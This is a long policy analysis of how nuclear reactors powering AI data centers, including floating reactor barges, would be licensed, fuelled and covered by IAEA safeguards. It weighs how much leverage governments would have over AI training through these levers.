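President Trump's executive order *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on May 23, 2025, could let some AI data centers use reactors without an NRC licence. Trump told the Energy Department to use all its legal powers to approve privately funded reactors at the department's sites, partly to power AI. The goal was to have the first one running within 30 months, by November 2027. He also told the Army to start a reactor at a domestic base by September 30, 2028, with the Army as its regulator.

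The limits of the Energy Department's authority over these reactors are unclear. The department and the military may regulate noncommercial reactors, such as demonstration projects and defense facilities, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026). A private reactor that sells power to an AI company looks commercial even if it stands on federal land.

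Leaving the grid might help a developer avoid NRC licensing. A 1974 law requires the NRC to license the Energy Department's new demonstration reactors if they supply a utility's system or are meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. A reactor that powers only the data center beside it would avoid the first condition, but probably not always the second.

Even without the NRC, the federal government would have plenty of control over a data center on an Energy Department site. As both landlord and reactor regulator, the department could set lease terms and order the reactor to shut down. But outsiders would probably learn less, because the department's approval process has no equivalent of the NRC's formal public hearings.

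A reactor test under either department can also shorten a later NRC review. On October 22, 2026, the NRC finalized a rule that lets commercial applicants rely on analyses and test data from the Energy Department or the military (Patel (2026), in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). The proposed version required applicants to account for any differences between the tested reactor and the commercial one.

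### Faster licensing and independent review

Supporters of these changes think the old rules were needlessly slow, especially for small reactors. Trump signed a separate order that day, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the order, 133 of the reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour, so a long review costs them more. Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to cap its fees so that it has a reason to finish on time.

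There is a good case for different rules, because a small gas-cooled reactor works quite differently from the large water-cooled plants the rules were written for. But licensing was only part of the reason companies built so little. The NRC approved 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and companies finished two of them. High costs, weak demand and cheap gas stopped most of the others. Dow's plan to wait until at least 2028 also suggests that getting a permit quickly does not guarantee that a reactor will be built soon.

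Under an October 2025 agreement, the NRC looks only at new risks or issues in designs that the Energy Department has already approved. Some scientists and former regulators warned that this could endanger public health (Camacho, 2025, *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing*). Trump also ordered the NRC to cut its outside advisory committee to the legal minimum and to include promoting nuclear power in its mission. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s partly because many people thought the previous agency's jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power conflicted.

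NRC staff may observe the other departments' reviews, ask questions and submit comments, under guidance described in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026). This gives them much less power than a right to refuse approval would.

The reliance on Energy Department reviews seems more worrying than the 18-month deadline. The NRC can meet a deadline by hiring more reviewers, but if it skips a question that the Energy Department has already answered, there may be no independent check of the answer. Long Mott is not yet a full test of the faster process. According to Udinmwen, critics of its permit complained that the NRC had put off critical safety questions. Part 50 allows this because a construction permit does not require a final design, so the NRC will face the harder decision when it considers the operating licence.

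### How a reactor licence compares with a grid connection

Outsiders learn about a reactor earlier than they usually learn about a grid connection. Anyone could follow Long Mott's application on the NRC's website for more than a year before the NRC issued the permit, whereas utilities often keep a customer's connection request confidential. The NRC also has to explain a project's purpose in its environmental review, so it would probably mention a data center next door, though it would have no reason to list the chips or the AI models.

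The NRC might eventually get less notice of new small reactors. Trump told it to consider general licences, which let any company that meets set conditions go ahead without a separate review. If the NRC used these licences for whole reactors and did not require companies to register each one, it might not know about some new sites.

The NRC can set far more detailed conditions than a utility can. A reactor licence typically covers maximum power, staffing, guards, computer security and emergency plans, all of which concern nuclear safety and security. The U.S. Coast Guard and NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed in June 2026, describes the NRC's duties as protecting health, safety, national security and the environment in connection with nuclear material. The dangers of an AI model do not come from nuclear material, so the NRC could hardly refuse a licence because of what the computers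 were training.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can prevent a reactor from operating by refusing it a license, or order a running reactor to shut down. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. A grid operator can cut power to a data center faster, but normally only during a grid emergency.

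An order to shut down a reactor would affect an off-grid data center most. A grid-connected site that lost its reactor could draw power from the utility, but an off-grid site that depends on one reactor would have only batteries and backup generators. A developer who left the grid to escape outside control would therefore give a single federal agency more power to stop the computers, although only for reasons of nuclear safety or security.

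### A reactor barge from three countries

In US waters, the NRC would license the reactor on a barge and decide how many people must operate it. The Coast Guard would inspect the vessel and set rules for the rest of the crew. Each agency would enforce its own rules, but they have agreed to notify each other promptly, so a developer who approached one would soon hear from the other. Farther out on the continental shelf, the Interior Department would lease the seabed and the NRC would still license the reactor, under the Marine Minerals Administration and NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding*. Nobody had proposed a commercial project there by August 2026, according to Digges's *Floating nuclear power was a Russian curiosity* (2026).

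Licensing gets more complicated when several countries are involved, as they would be if a South Korean shipyard built and fueled a reactor barge, the owner registered it in Liberia, and tugs towed it to an Indonesian harbor to power a data center.

| Stage | Who would approve it |
|---|---|
| Building the hull | A classification society, usually on Liberia's behalf |
| Loading fuel and testing the reactor | South Korea's nuclear regulator |
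| Export | The South Korean government |
| Towing the barge with fuel aboard | Liberia for the vessel; unsettled for the reactor |
| Running the reactor in the harbor | Indonesia's nuclear regulator |
| Refuelling and dismantling | Indonesia or South Korea, depending on where the work takes place |

As the host country, Indonesia has the clearest role. Khartabil's *IAEA Activities in Transportable Nuclear Power Plants* reports that an IAEA study found the host country regulates the plant, whether a company from the host or the supplier country runs it. A host with little nuclear experience might rely heavily on the supplier's safety review, but it would still have to issue the licence.

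The biggest gap in the rules concerns the tow. International rules for moving radioactive material rely on a strong package for safety, and a large reactor will not fit in one. Khartabil also notes that no code covers the design of ships that carry reactors with irradiated fuel. The yard could avoid most of this problem by delivering the barge without fuel, but Indonesia would then need the equipment and staff to load it. Otherwise, the governments involved could make a special agreement for the tow.

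A reactor barge on the high seas would have no host country. Its flag state would be the natural regulator, but the countries with the largest open ship registries have no nuclear power plants and little experience licensing them. A company whose home country had a strong nuclear regulator would probably also need that country's approval to build or export the reactor.

### New international rules

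The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has had a safety code for nuclear merchant ships since 1981. *Revision of the Code of Safety for Nuclear Merchant Ships* (2025), by the Republic of Korea, the United States and others, calls the code outdated and a barrier to new technology. The IMO plans to finish and adopt a new version in 2030, according to its *Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction (SDC 12), 19-23 January 2026* (2026). The new rules would probably take effect in 2032 at the earliest.

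The IMO's new safety code for nuclear-powered ships may not cover barges. Russia proposed extending the code and the related treaty rules to floating nuclear plants without engines, but the IMO's safety committee declined, according to the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Roadmap for the revision of the Code of Safety* (2026). The committee left open the possibility of separate, voluntary provisions later. A nuclear-powered ship full of servers could therefore fall under the new code while a barge with the same reactor and servers would not.

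A ship that meets the code may still have trouble finding a port that will accept it. France's *Proposed road map method of work and amendment to the revision* (2026) stresses that countries will need to trust one another's oversight before they let nuclear merchant ships into their waters.

The IAEA's new program, Atomic Technologies Licensed for Applications at Sea (ATLAS), covers both ships and floating power plants. It began in Washington on August 26 and 27, 2026, with a statement of support from 26 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Multinational support for ATLAS maritime nuclear initiative*. The signatories include the United States, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea, and also Greece, Norway and Singapore, which have large shipping industries. Russia, which has the only operating floating plant, and China did not sign. Neither did Liberia, Panama or the Marshall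 Islands, where many shipowners would want to register nuclear vessels.

ATLAS's six project groups were due to start work in 2026 on safety, security, regulation and safeguards (checks that nuclear material stays out of weapons). The IAEA thinks some reactor designs could be ready in the 2030s. The countries' statement commits them to little beyond coordination and dialogue, and the IAEA has not announced a date for a finished set of rules.

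The IAEA and the IMO also have different priorities. Kwong and Dalton (2026), in *A Nuclear Odyssey at Sea*, suggest a compromise that gives the nuclear side strong safeguards and the shipping side efficient licensing. Shipowners may still object to the cost of keeping several licensed reactor operators on board. This cost would matter less for a data center barge, because the chips cost so much more than the crew.

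## Does dependence on enriched uranium create a new chokepoint?

A reactor needs fuel as well as a licence, and four companies do nearly all of the world's uranium enrichment. The governments behind them could keep a new nuclear-powered data center from starting by withholding fuel, especially if its reactors need HALEU (high-assay low-enriched uranium, which is between 5% and 20% uranium-235). Stopping a plant already running would take much longer, because a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel inside it. If other governments refused fuel, that would do little to stop a project backed by Russia or China, which together control about 60% of the world's enrichment capacity.

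### From the mine to the spent fuel

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Kazakhstan mined roughly 39% of the world's uranium in 2024, Canada 24% and Namibia 12%, and several other countries mined smaller amounts. With that many sellers, no single government can easily cut off a buyer.

A conversion plant then turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Only Canada, China, France, Russia and the United States do this on a large scale. WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities* (2026) lists plants for about 15,350 tonnes a year in France and 9,200 in Canada. That is about 22% and 13%, respectively, of the 68,920 tonnes the world's reactors needed in 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Fuel Report*.

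Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually to 3–5%. Plants spin uranium gas in thousands of fast centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 outward. The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort this takes. The capacities below are sums of the plant-by-plant estimates for 2025 in Kristensen and Korda (2026), *World nuclear forces*.

| Company | Who controls it | Plants | Million SWU a year | Share |
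|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | Russian state | Russia | 29.0 | 44% |
| Urenco | British and Dutch states, two German utilities | Britain, Netherlands, Germany, United States | 17.5 | 27% |
| CNNC | Chinese state | China | About 11.2 | 17% |
| Orano | French state | France | 7.5 | 11% |
| All others | Various | Brazil, India, Japan and others | About 0.3 | Under 1% |

Next, a fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets, seals them in metal rods and bundles the rods into assemblies. The US Geological Survey (USGS) counts 12 countries with commercial-scale plants that serve foreign customers. A country's share of total capacity is a poor guide to whether it can supply a given reactor, because an assembly for one reactor design will not fit another. Ukraine tested its first American-made assemblies in a Russian-designed reactor in 2005, but it did not load American fuel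 into its smaller Russian-designed reactors until 2023.

Used fuel gives outsiders the least leverage. France has about three quarters of the operating capacity for reprocessing fuel from ordinary water-cooled reactors, but most owners can store their used fuel instead. A barge has less room to store it, so a floating plant would eventually need a port or supplier willing to take it.

Enrichment is the most promising stage at which to withhold fuel. It has few suppliers, and governments already guard it closely because centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons material. Exporting enriched uranium normally requires a government licence.

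### The work in a year's fuel

Reactors that supply 1.1 GW of electricity at 33% efficiency produce about 3.3 GW of heat, or 1,217 gigawatt-days in a year. If each tonne of fuel yields 50 gigawatt-days before it has to come out, the site needs about 24.3 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (LEU) a year. The enrichment this requires is:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

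P, T and F are the masses in kilograms of the enriched product, the leftover uranium (tails) and the natural feed. The lowercase letters are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either one, so the formula measures how much more separated the isotopes are at the end than at the start.

Suppose the plant makes 5% fuel from natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 0.25% in the tails. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, so each kilogram of fuel takes (5 − 0.25) ÷ (0.711 − 0.25) = 10.3 kg of feed and leaves 9.3 kg of tails. Then:

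SWU per kilogram = 2.65 + 9.3 × 5.96 − 10.3 × 4.87 ≈ 7.9

World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives the same figure. A year's fuel for the site therefore takes about 190,000 SWU and 250 tonnes of natural uranium. The association's rule of thumb, 140,000 SWU a year for a 1 GW reactor, would give about 154,000 SWU. This estimate is probably lower because typical reactors use slightly less enriched fuel and occasionally stop to refuel.

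Either way, one site would use only about 0.3% of the world's enrichment capacity. Even a 16 GW training run, the top of the forecast for 2030, would need about 2.8 million SWU a year, or 4% of that capacity. AI companies are therefore unlikely to exhaust the world's capacity. Their problem would be getting a contract with a supplier whose government allows the sale.

The site's operators could hardly enrich the uranium themselves. The World Nuclear Association puts the capacity of a European centrifuge at 40 to 100 SWU a year, so the site would need about 1,900 to 4,800 machines. Few governments would let a private company build such a plant without close supervision.

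For HALEU at 19.75%, each kilogram takes 42.3 kg of natural uranium and leaves 41.3 kg of tails:

SWU per kilogram = 0.85 + 41.3 × 5.96 − 42.3 × 4.87 ≈ 41

That is five times the work per kilogram, but reactors designed for HALEU generally get more energy from each kilogram. If such a reactor got 160 gigawatt-days of heat from each tonne and turned 40% of it into electricity, a 1.1 GW site would need about 6.3 tonnes a year. Enriching that much would take about 260,000 SWU, only a third more than for the LEU.

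About four fifths of the enrichment work in a kilogram of HALEU goes into reaching 5% enrichment, which ordinary plants do routinely. Only the last fifth requires a plant licensed to enrich further. Above 10%, suppliers also need tighter security and different transport containers. Centrus Energy, the American company that makes HALEU, fell behind its planned output in 2024 because the government was slow to provide suitable cylinders.

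### Who can supply HALEU?

Until recently, Russia was the only commercial source of HALEU, and this had already delayed reactors. TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, had expected to buy its first fuel from Russia. It gave up that plan after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in December 2022 it announced that its Wyoming plant would be delayed by at least two years. In 2023 Saltfoss Energy, a Danish developer of reactor barges then called Seaborg, switched its design from HALEU to ordinary LEU because it feared that HALEU would not be available in time.

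The United States now has a small supply. Centrus runs 16 centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio, and delivered its first 900 kg batch to the Energy Department in June 2025. It finished another 900 kg in mid-June 2026, bringing the total to more than 1,900 kg, according to Power Magazine. The plant makes 900 kg a year, about a seventh of what the 1.1 GW site would use.

Centrus also depends on other enrichers. Making 900 kg of HALEU from natural uranium would take about 37,000 SWU, but Kristensen and Korda put the Piketon plant's capacity at 3,000 to 4,000 SWU a year. The plant can make 900 kg only by starting with uranium that another plant has already enriched.

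In July 2026, Centrus signed a $900 million contract with the Energy Department to expand its HALEU production. It plans to make 12 tonnes a year, twice its earlier target, and the first new capacity should start in 2029, according to *Centrus finalizes HALEU contract with the Department of Energy* (2026) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. Twelve tonnes would supply about two of the 1.1 GW sites. Centrus has already agreed to supply HALEU for up to five of the developer Oklo's reactors from 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026). In August it also agreed to enrich uranium for X-energy, whose reactors Amazon wants to use.

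Urenco plans a line in Britain that could make up to 27 tonnes of enriched uranium a year from 2031, according to IPFM's *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026). Its plant at Eunice, New Mexico, is licensed to enrich uranium up to 10%, which is enough for some new reactor designs but not for those that need the highest enrichment. Orano's plans for France and Tennessee are mainly for ordinary LEU. General Matter, a new US company, appears to want to make HALEU in Kentucky but has not yet built a plant.

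While HALEU remains scarce, the US government can influence which reactors start first. In 2025 the Energy Department promised some of its own supply to a first group of five companies, including TerraPower, Kairos Power and X-energy's fuel subsidiary. It is also negotiating with five companies over nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium, some of which could become reactor fuel without enrichment. The department could attach conditions about AI to such offers if it had a legal basis for them.

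This influence is likely to shrink as private sales grow. Centrus had begun producing HALEU for commercial use by November 2026 (Hupp, 2026, *What Centrus Energy (LEU) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). Once several companies sell it, a reactor developer will no longer have to wait for a federal allocation.

### The American ban on Russian uranium

The United States once had plenty of its own enrichment capacity. Platov (2025) lists 10.3 million SWU a year in 2010 for the company that became Centrus, and none in 2015. Russia replaced much of the lost capacity.

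In 2024, Congress banned imports of enriched and natural uranium from Russia in response to its invasion of Ukraine. The ban took effect on August 11. According to NRC's *Uranium import ban*, the energy secretary can waive it if a reactor has no workable alternative or if the import is in the national interest. The law caps waived imports at about 470 tonnes for 2025, 464 for 2026 and 459 for 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Passes Legislation to Ban Imports of Russian Uranium* (2024). No waiver can extend past the end of 2027.

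So far the law has barely reduced American dependence. US reactor operators bought about 3.28 million SWU from Russia in 2025, according to federal data in nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026). That was almost 26% of their total, compared with 17% a decade earlier. If that uranium was enriched to about 4.5%, it would have used almost exactly the year's cap. Even Centrus sought waivers to import Russian fuel. Haberler's *Rosatom Genel Müdürü Likhachev, ABD'nin Rusya'sız nükleer üretim artışını zor buldu* (2026) reports that Rosatom's chief executive expects similar American imports in 2027.

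Sobalvarro (2025) estimates that without Russian supplies, the United States would lack about a quarter of the enriched uranium it needs in 2028 and would have to import more from allies. Urenco is adding capacity at Eunice, but its next large plant there will not start production until 2032. New data center reactors would compete for fuel with existing plants that supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity, and the government would probably put those plants first.

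The shortage should ease in the 2030s. If Urenco and Orano build everything they have planned in Eunice, New Mexico, and in Tennessee, the two sites will have about 14.5 million SWU of capacity, close to current US demand of about 15 million. European companies would own both plants. The World Nuclear Association notes that Urenco does not share its centrifuge technology with the countries that host its plants, so the US government can regulate the Eunice plant but does not manage it.

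### What happened when suppliers refused

Russia has threatened to cut off American uranium customers but has not followed through for long. Days after President Biden signed the ban on Russian uranium in May 2024, Rosatom's export company Tenex sent them a legal notice. S&P Global reported that Tenex would stop enriching and delivering their uranium unless they guaranteed payment whether or not they got a waiver. They had 60 days to obtain a waiver or risk losing their place in line, according to The Deep Dive's *Retaliation To US Ban On Russian Uranium Seems To Have Begun*. In November 2024 the Russian government restricted exports to the United States and required a separate licence for each exception. The trade continued in 2025 because American utilities still wanted the fuel and Russia wanted the money.

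Earlier cases suggest that a buyer refused fuel by one country can find another seller. The United States had agreed to fuel two reactors at Tarapur, India, but India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 and would not open every nuclear site to inspection. A 1978 American law made further exports very difficult. France took over in 1982, China and Russia provided fuel later, and the reactors kept running. South Africa got around an American refusal in the early 1980s by buying enriched uranium in Europe, and started its first power reactor in 1984.

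Iran had more trouble finding a replacement. In the 1970s it bought a share in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment plant, which should have entitled it to some of the enriched uranium. France withheld the uranium after the 1979 revolution, and Iran later cited this as a reason to build its own centrifuges.

These disputes were about weapons, inspections and war, which governments already took very seriously. Even so, the Indian and South African cases show that one government's refusal to sell fuel may achieve little if another will sell it. Getting suppliers to agree to refuse fuel over how a customer trains AI models would probably be harder. The HALEU delays are stronger evidence that fuel can block a project, because those buyers had no acceptable second seller.

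### How long a reactor can run without new fuel

If a supplier cut off fuel at a random moment, a reactor that refuels every 18 months would have nine months of fuel left on average. One of *Akademik Lomonosov*'s reactors, with its three-year core, would have about 18 months. Any reload fuel already on site would extend these times. Operators of water-cooled reactors can often stretch the old fuel somewhat further by letting power fall gradually.

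Nine months is long enough to train a frontier model, and 18 months is probably enough to train several. The plant's owner could also buy power elsewhere before the plant had to close. A fuel cut-off is therefore better suited to limiting a company's growth over several years than to interrupting a particular training run.

Some new designs would give suppliers even less leverage. Fuel enriched to 5–10% can support longer runs in ordinary reactors, and some developers of small reactors want sealed cores that last a decade or more. But X-energy's Xe-100 would give suppliers more leverage, because it takes in fresh balls of fuel while it runs and carries little in reserve. If deliveries stopped and the owner had no stockpile, it would probably start to lose power within months.

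An owner who plans ahead can stockpile fuel fairly easily. A year's enriched uranium for the 1.1 GW site would fit in 16 standard transport cylinders, using the World Nuclear Association's figure of 1.54 tonnes per cylinder. A gas-powered site of the same size would need 18 large tankers of gas a year. At an assumed $5,000 per kilogram, the finished nuclear fuel would cost about $120 million a year, less than 1% of the $17 billion price of a gigawatt of chips. The owner would have to stockpile finished fuel assemblies, because a data center can't use enriched uranium until a fabricator has made it into fuel.

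Suppliers could prevent this by selling only one reload at a time. They could also require the buyer to accept inspections and ask permission before passing the fuel to anyone else. They would have the most leverage before the first delivery, because the reactors can't produce power without fuel. If the reactors ran for three years between refuellings, the first load for a 1.1 GW site would be about 73 tonnes, and the buyer would need an export licence for all of it before switching on any chips.

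### Whose refusal would matter?

Russia enriches far more uranium than its own reactors need, so no foreign supplier can pressure a data center there by withholding fuel. China is nearly as secure. The nuclear researcher Hui Zhang (2026) uses satellite images to estimate that China's capacity will reach about 14.4 million SWU a year by late 2026 or 2027, enough for the 110 GW of reactors it plans to have by 2030. China still imports much of its natural uranium, but it can buy from several mining countries, so cutting off its supply would be very hard.

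China may soon have fuel to export as well. The World Nuclear Association expects CNNC to have 17 million SWU of capacity in 2030, and the reactors in Zhang's estimate would use about 14.3 million. The difference could fuel about 14 sites of 1.1 GW, though this is only a rough comparison of two forecasts. CNNC is already looking for foreign customers.

Urenco and Orano have about 38% of the world's enrichment capacity, so the governments of Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and France could deny fuel to many projects if they worked together. The United States could join them, since it licenses exports from the enrichment plants in Eunice and Piketon. But a Rosatom reactor barge would run on Russian fuel, which Russia could withhold but Western governments could not. China could eventually have the same power over its own customers.

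Fuel controls would matter most if a Western company wanted to run Western reactors in a country with a weak nuclear regulator. The host country might approve the plant with little scrutiny, but the company would still need enriched uranium from abroad, probably from a supplier whose government could refuse an export licence. Fuel controls would add much less in the United States, where the NRC can already stop a reactor directly.

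## Do IAEA safeguards reach a reactor at sea, and what could they stop?

IAEA inspectors would check a reactor barge in most countries' coastal waters, but only to make sure that nobody diverted its fuel to weapons. The barge could power any AI training run without breaking the IAEA's rules. Farther out to sea, it is less clear which country would have to let the inspectors aboard, and in some cases none would. The supplier's government has much more control than the IAEA over how a customer uses a reactor, and could probably attach conditions about AI to a sale, although no government appears to have done so.

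### How inspectors keep track of fuel

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Its other members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and each must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all its peaceful nuclear material.

Safeguards on a new reactor begin with design information, which the government must send to the IAEA as soon as it decides to build. According to the IAEA's 2013 study *Legal and Institutional Issues of Transportable Nuclear Power Plants*, this includes the plant's purpose, capacity, location and layout, how nuclear material moves through it, and how the operator accounts for that material. Inspectors can then visit the site to check that construction matches the design.

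Once fuel arrives, the operator keeps a record of every assembly and the government reports the totals. Inspectors count the assemblies, compare their serial numbers with the records and measure their radiation. Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a hatch or container.

Most countries have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and lets inspectors into more places. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) counts 141 states with a protocol in force. It warns that the IAEA has only a limited ability to detect undeclared nuclear work in a state without one.

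If material goes missing or a government refuses access, the IAEA's director general reports to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The board can find the government in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board made such a finding against Iran in September 2005, and the first UN sanctions followed 15 months later, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Even a clear breach of safeguards would therefore be unlikely to interrupt a training run.

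### Little coverage where most frontier AI is

The five nuclear-weapon states have no duty under the NPT to accept safeguards. Each has instead signed a voluntary-offer agreement, under which the government lists facilities it is willing to open, the IAEA selects some, all or none of them, and the government can withdraw a facility at any time. All five also have Additional Protocols, but four of these cover only activities with some connection to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

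This seriously limits oversight of AI through safeguards, because nearly all frontier AI developers are in the United States and China. The IAEA would inspect a reactor powering a data center in Texas or Guangdong only if the government offered it for inspection and the agency chose to assign inspectors to it. The agency would have little reason to do so, since both countries already have nuclear weapons.

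### A Russian barge in an Indonesian harbor

Safeguards would matter more for an exported barge. For example, Rosatom could build and fuel one in Russia, run it in an Indonesian harbor and take it back to Russia to refuel. Indonesia has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

| Stage | Who controls the fuel | What the IAEA learns or can check |
|---|---|---|
| Building and fuelling | Russia | Indonesia should send design information once it decides to import the barge; Russia need not open the yard |
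| Delivery | Russia, until an agreed handover | Russia reports the reactor's export; Indonesia gives advance notice of the fuel |
| Operation | Rosatom's crew, in Indonesian waters | Indonesia declares the fuel and must admit inspectors |
| Return | Indonesia is responsible until an agreed handover | Indonesia gives notice at least two weeks before anyone prepares the fuel for shipping; Russia reports its arrival |
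| Unloading | Russia | Inspectors can check only if Russia offers the site and the IAEA selects it |

Safeguards are weakest at the fuelling stage, because the IAEA cannot insist on observing it in a nuclear-weapon state. The 2013 study recommends that such a state let inspectors verify the reactor's design during construction, but this would be voluntary. If the barge were built in South Korea, safeguards would apply from the start, because South Korea is a non-nuclear-weapon state and must declare both the reactor and its fuel.

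The two governments must agree on when responsibility for the fuel passes from one to the other, which can be no later than the fuel's arrival. Under the standard agreement, a country is also not responsible for nuclear material merely because a ship flying its flag carries it. Liberia would therefore not have to account for the fuel during the tow just because the barge was registered there.

In *International Legal Interaction between the State of Manufacture and the Host State*, the Russian specialists Kuchinov, Lysenko and Khlopkov propose a "manufacture-own-deliver-operate-return" model for this kind of export. A Russian organization would own and run the barge throughout its life, while the host country would provide the berth, the power lines and armed guards outside. They accept that Russian ownership would not relieve the host of its safeguards duties. Indonesia would have to declare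 the fuel and bring inspectors aboard, even though it neither owned the fuel nor ran the plant.

Kuchinov and colleagues also want the barge to be immune from local jurisdiction, with strict limits on when local staff could board. Yet they propose that the operator hold a licence from the host's nuclear regulator, which could hardly enforce it without free access to the barge. If the barge also carried the computers, as in the ABS design, the same immunity could keep Indonesian officials away from them.

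A country with no nuclear plants would have to learn all this quickly. The 2013 study estimates that a first nuclear plant on land takes 10 to 15 years from the government's decision to operation, which leaves plenty of time to train a regulator, but a barge could arrive much sooner. *Applicability of the Milestones Approach to Deployments of Transportable Nuclear Power Plants*, from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, suggests that the host would need more help from the supplier country to meet its safeguards duties. The host would then rely on the supplier country's government to help it oversee a company from that country.

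The reports could also be complicated. In *International transfer and operation of floating nuclear power plants*, Dimech, Tepper and colleagues (2024) draw on experience at ASNO to warn that a host may have one set of duties to the IAEA and another under its agreements with supplier countries. They see no single simple solution and advise governments to talk to the IAEA early and often.

Mobility creates a further problem because governments usually report a plant's location once a year. Williams and Osborn (2020), in *System Studies for Global Nuclear Assurance and Security (GNAS)*, point out that a floating plant could have moved by the time anyone read the report. They worry less about the theft of a few fuel assemblies than about a host keeping the whole vessel and hiding it at sea.

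By Williams and Osborn's figures, each fresh fuel assembly on a barge like *Akademik Lomonosov* contains about 5 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's threshold for concern is 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, so a thief would need 15 assemblies and a way to enrich the uranium further. (Williams and Osborn put one assembly at about a third of the threshold, but they seem to have counted all of its uranium, not just the uranium-235.) Taking the whole barge could yield much more material. After using three loads of fuel in each reactor, it would hold about 195 kg of plutonium, more than 24 times the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg, although extracting the plutonium would require a reprocessing plant.

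### A reactor that nobody on site can open

Inspectors can check what is inside the reactor at a large plant on land when workers open it to refuel, but they could not do this on Rosatom's planned export barge. Prosyanov, Lats and colleagues (2025), in a paper on IAEA monitoring equipment for Russian floating plants, describe it as a 100 MW design with no refuelling equipment or fuel store. Fuel can enter or leave only through hatches above the reactors, and only specialized yards in Russia have the equipment to move it.

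Under one proposal, inspectors would check the markings and radiation of the fresh fuel as workers load it, then put IAEA seals on the hatches. Electronic seals need no power from the barge and can report remotely. If the seals were intact when the barge returned, the IAEA could conclude that nobody had touched the fuel.

Prosyanov and colleagues, who work for Rosatom and the company that designs its marine reactors, consider this much simpler than safeguards at a large plant on land. They are right that inspectors would have fewer places to watch, and a host that cannot open the reactor is less likely to misuse the fuel. But these safeguards depend on the check at loading, which would take place in Russia with Russia's permission. If inspectors missed that check, an intact seal would show only that nothing had changed since it was attached.

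A broken seal would be harder to deal with, because it might mean theft or only damage by a storm or a careless crew member, and inspectors could not open the reactor in Indonesia to find out. Prosyanov and colleagues suggest checking the assemblies' markings before workers unload them in Russia, but that could be years later, and the IAEA normally aims to detect a diversion of spent fuel within about three months. The agency could ask for the barge to return early, but that would leave the data center without power.

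Grape, Branger and colleagues, in *Researching Nuclear Reactors Deployed at Sea from a 3S Perspective*, found surprisingly little research on safeguards for marine reactors. One option for a barge, so far only theoretical, is to detect neutrinos, particles that pass through a reactor's shielding and carry some information about the fuel.

Australia may set a precedent for safeguards on sealed reactors. It plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines whose reactors the United States or Britain will deliver as "complete, welded power units", according to Seed Daily. ASNO says Australia has been negotiating safeguards for them with the IAEA since May 2023. The talks concern a clause that lets a country take nuclear material out of normal safeguards for some military uses, such as submarine propulsion. The clause does not cover an ordinary commercial barge. A government might try to apply it to a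 reactor that powered a military data center, but that would be a new and contentious reading.

### Who answers for a reactor outside the territorial sea?

The standard comprehensive agreement covers peaceful nuclear activities within a country's territory, "under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". Territory includes the territorial sea, so the agreement clearly covers a reactor in the Indonesian harbor. An IAEA lawyer said at a 2023 agency meeting that a government must also report a plant in its contiguous zone, which extends to 24 nautical miles. For the rest of the EEZ, the lawyer left it to the government to decide, in light of the law of the sea, whether to report a plant.

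The 2026 chapter on floating nuclear plants in the book edited by Kraska and Lagdami argues that IAEA safeguards reach a fixed floating plant in a coastal state's exclusive economic zone (EEZ). The coastal state has jurisdiction over installations in its EEZ, and the chapter counts such a plant as an installation, as does an expert group on nuclear liability. The coastal state's safeguards agreement would therefore apply to the plant.

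This reasoning is persuasive for a permanently moored barge, because it follows the wording of the safeguards agreement and gives the job to a government close enough to do it. The comparison with liability is weaker support, since rules about who pays after an accident have little bearing on who must admit inspectors. The IAEA lawyer's answer also suggests that the coastal state has some choice, whereas under the chapter's reasoning it has a duty.

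The argument also depends on what counts as fixed. Fialkoff's earlier paper on nuclear security, *The Floating Chameleon*, suggests that a floating plant can be both a facility and a shipment, with different rules at different stages. An owner who moved a barge between anchorages every few months could claim that it was never fixed.

According to the chapter, it is unclear whether territory, jurisdiction or control should take priority. But the agreement joins them with "or", so the most natural reading is that any one of them is enough. Two countries could then both have to accept safeguards on the same barge, which would add paperwork but leave no gap in coverage.

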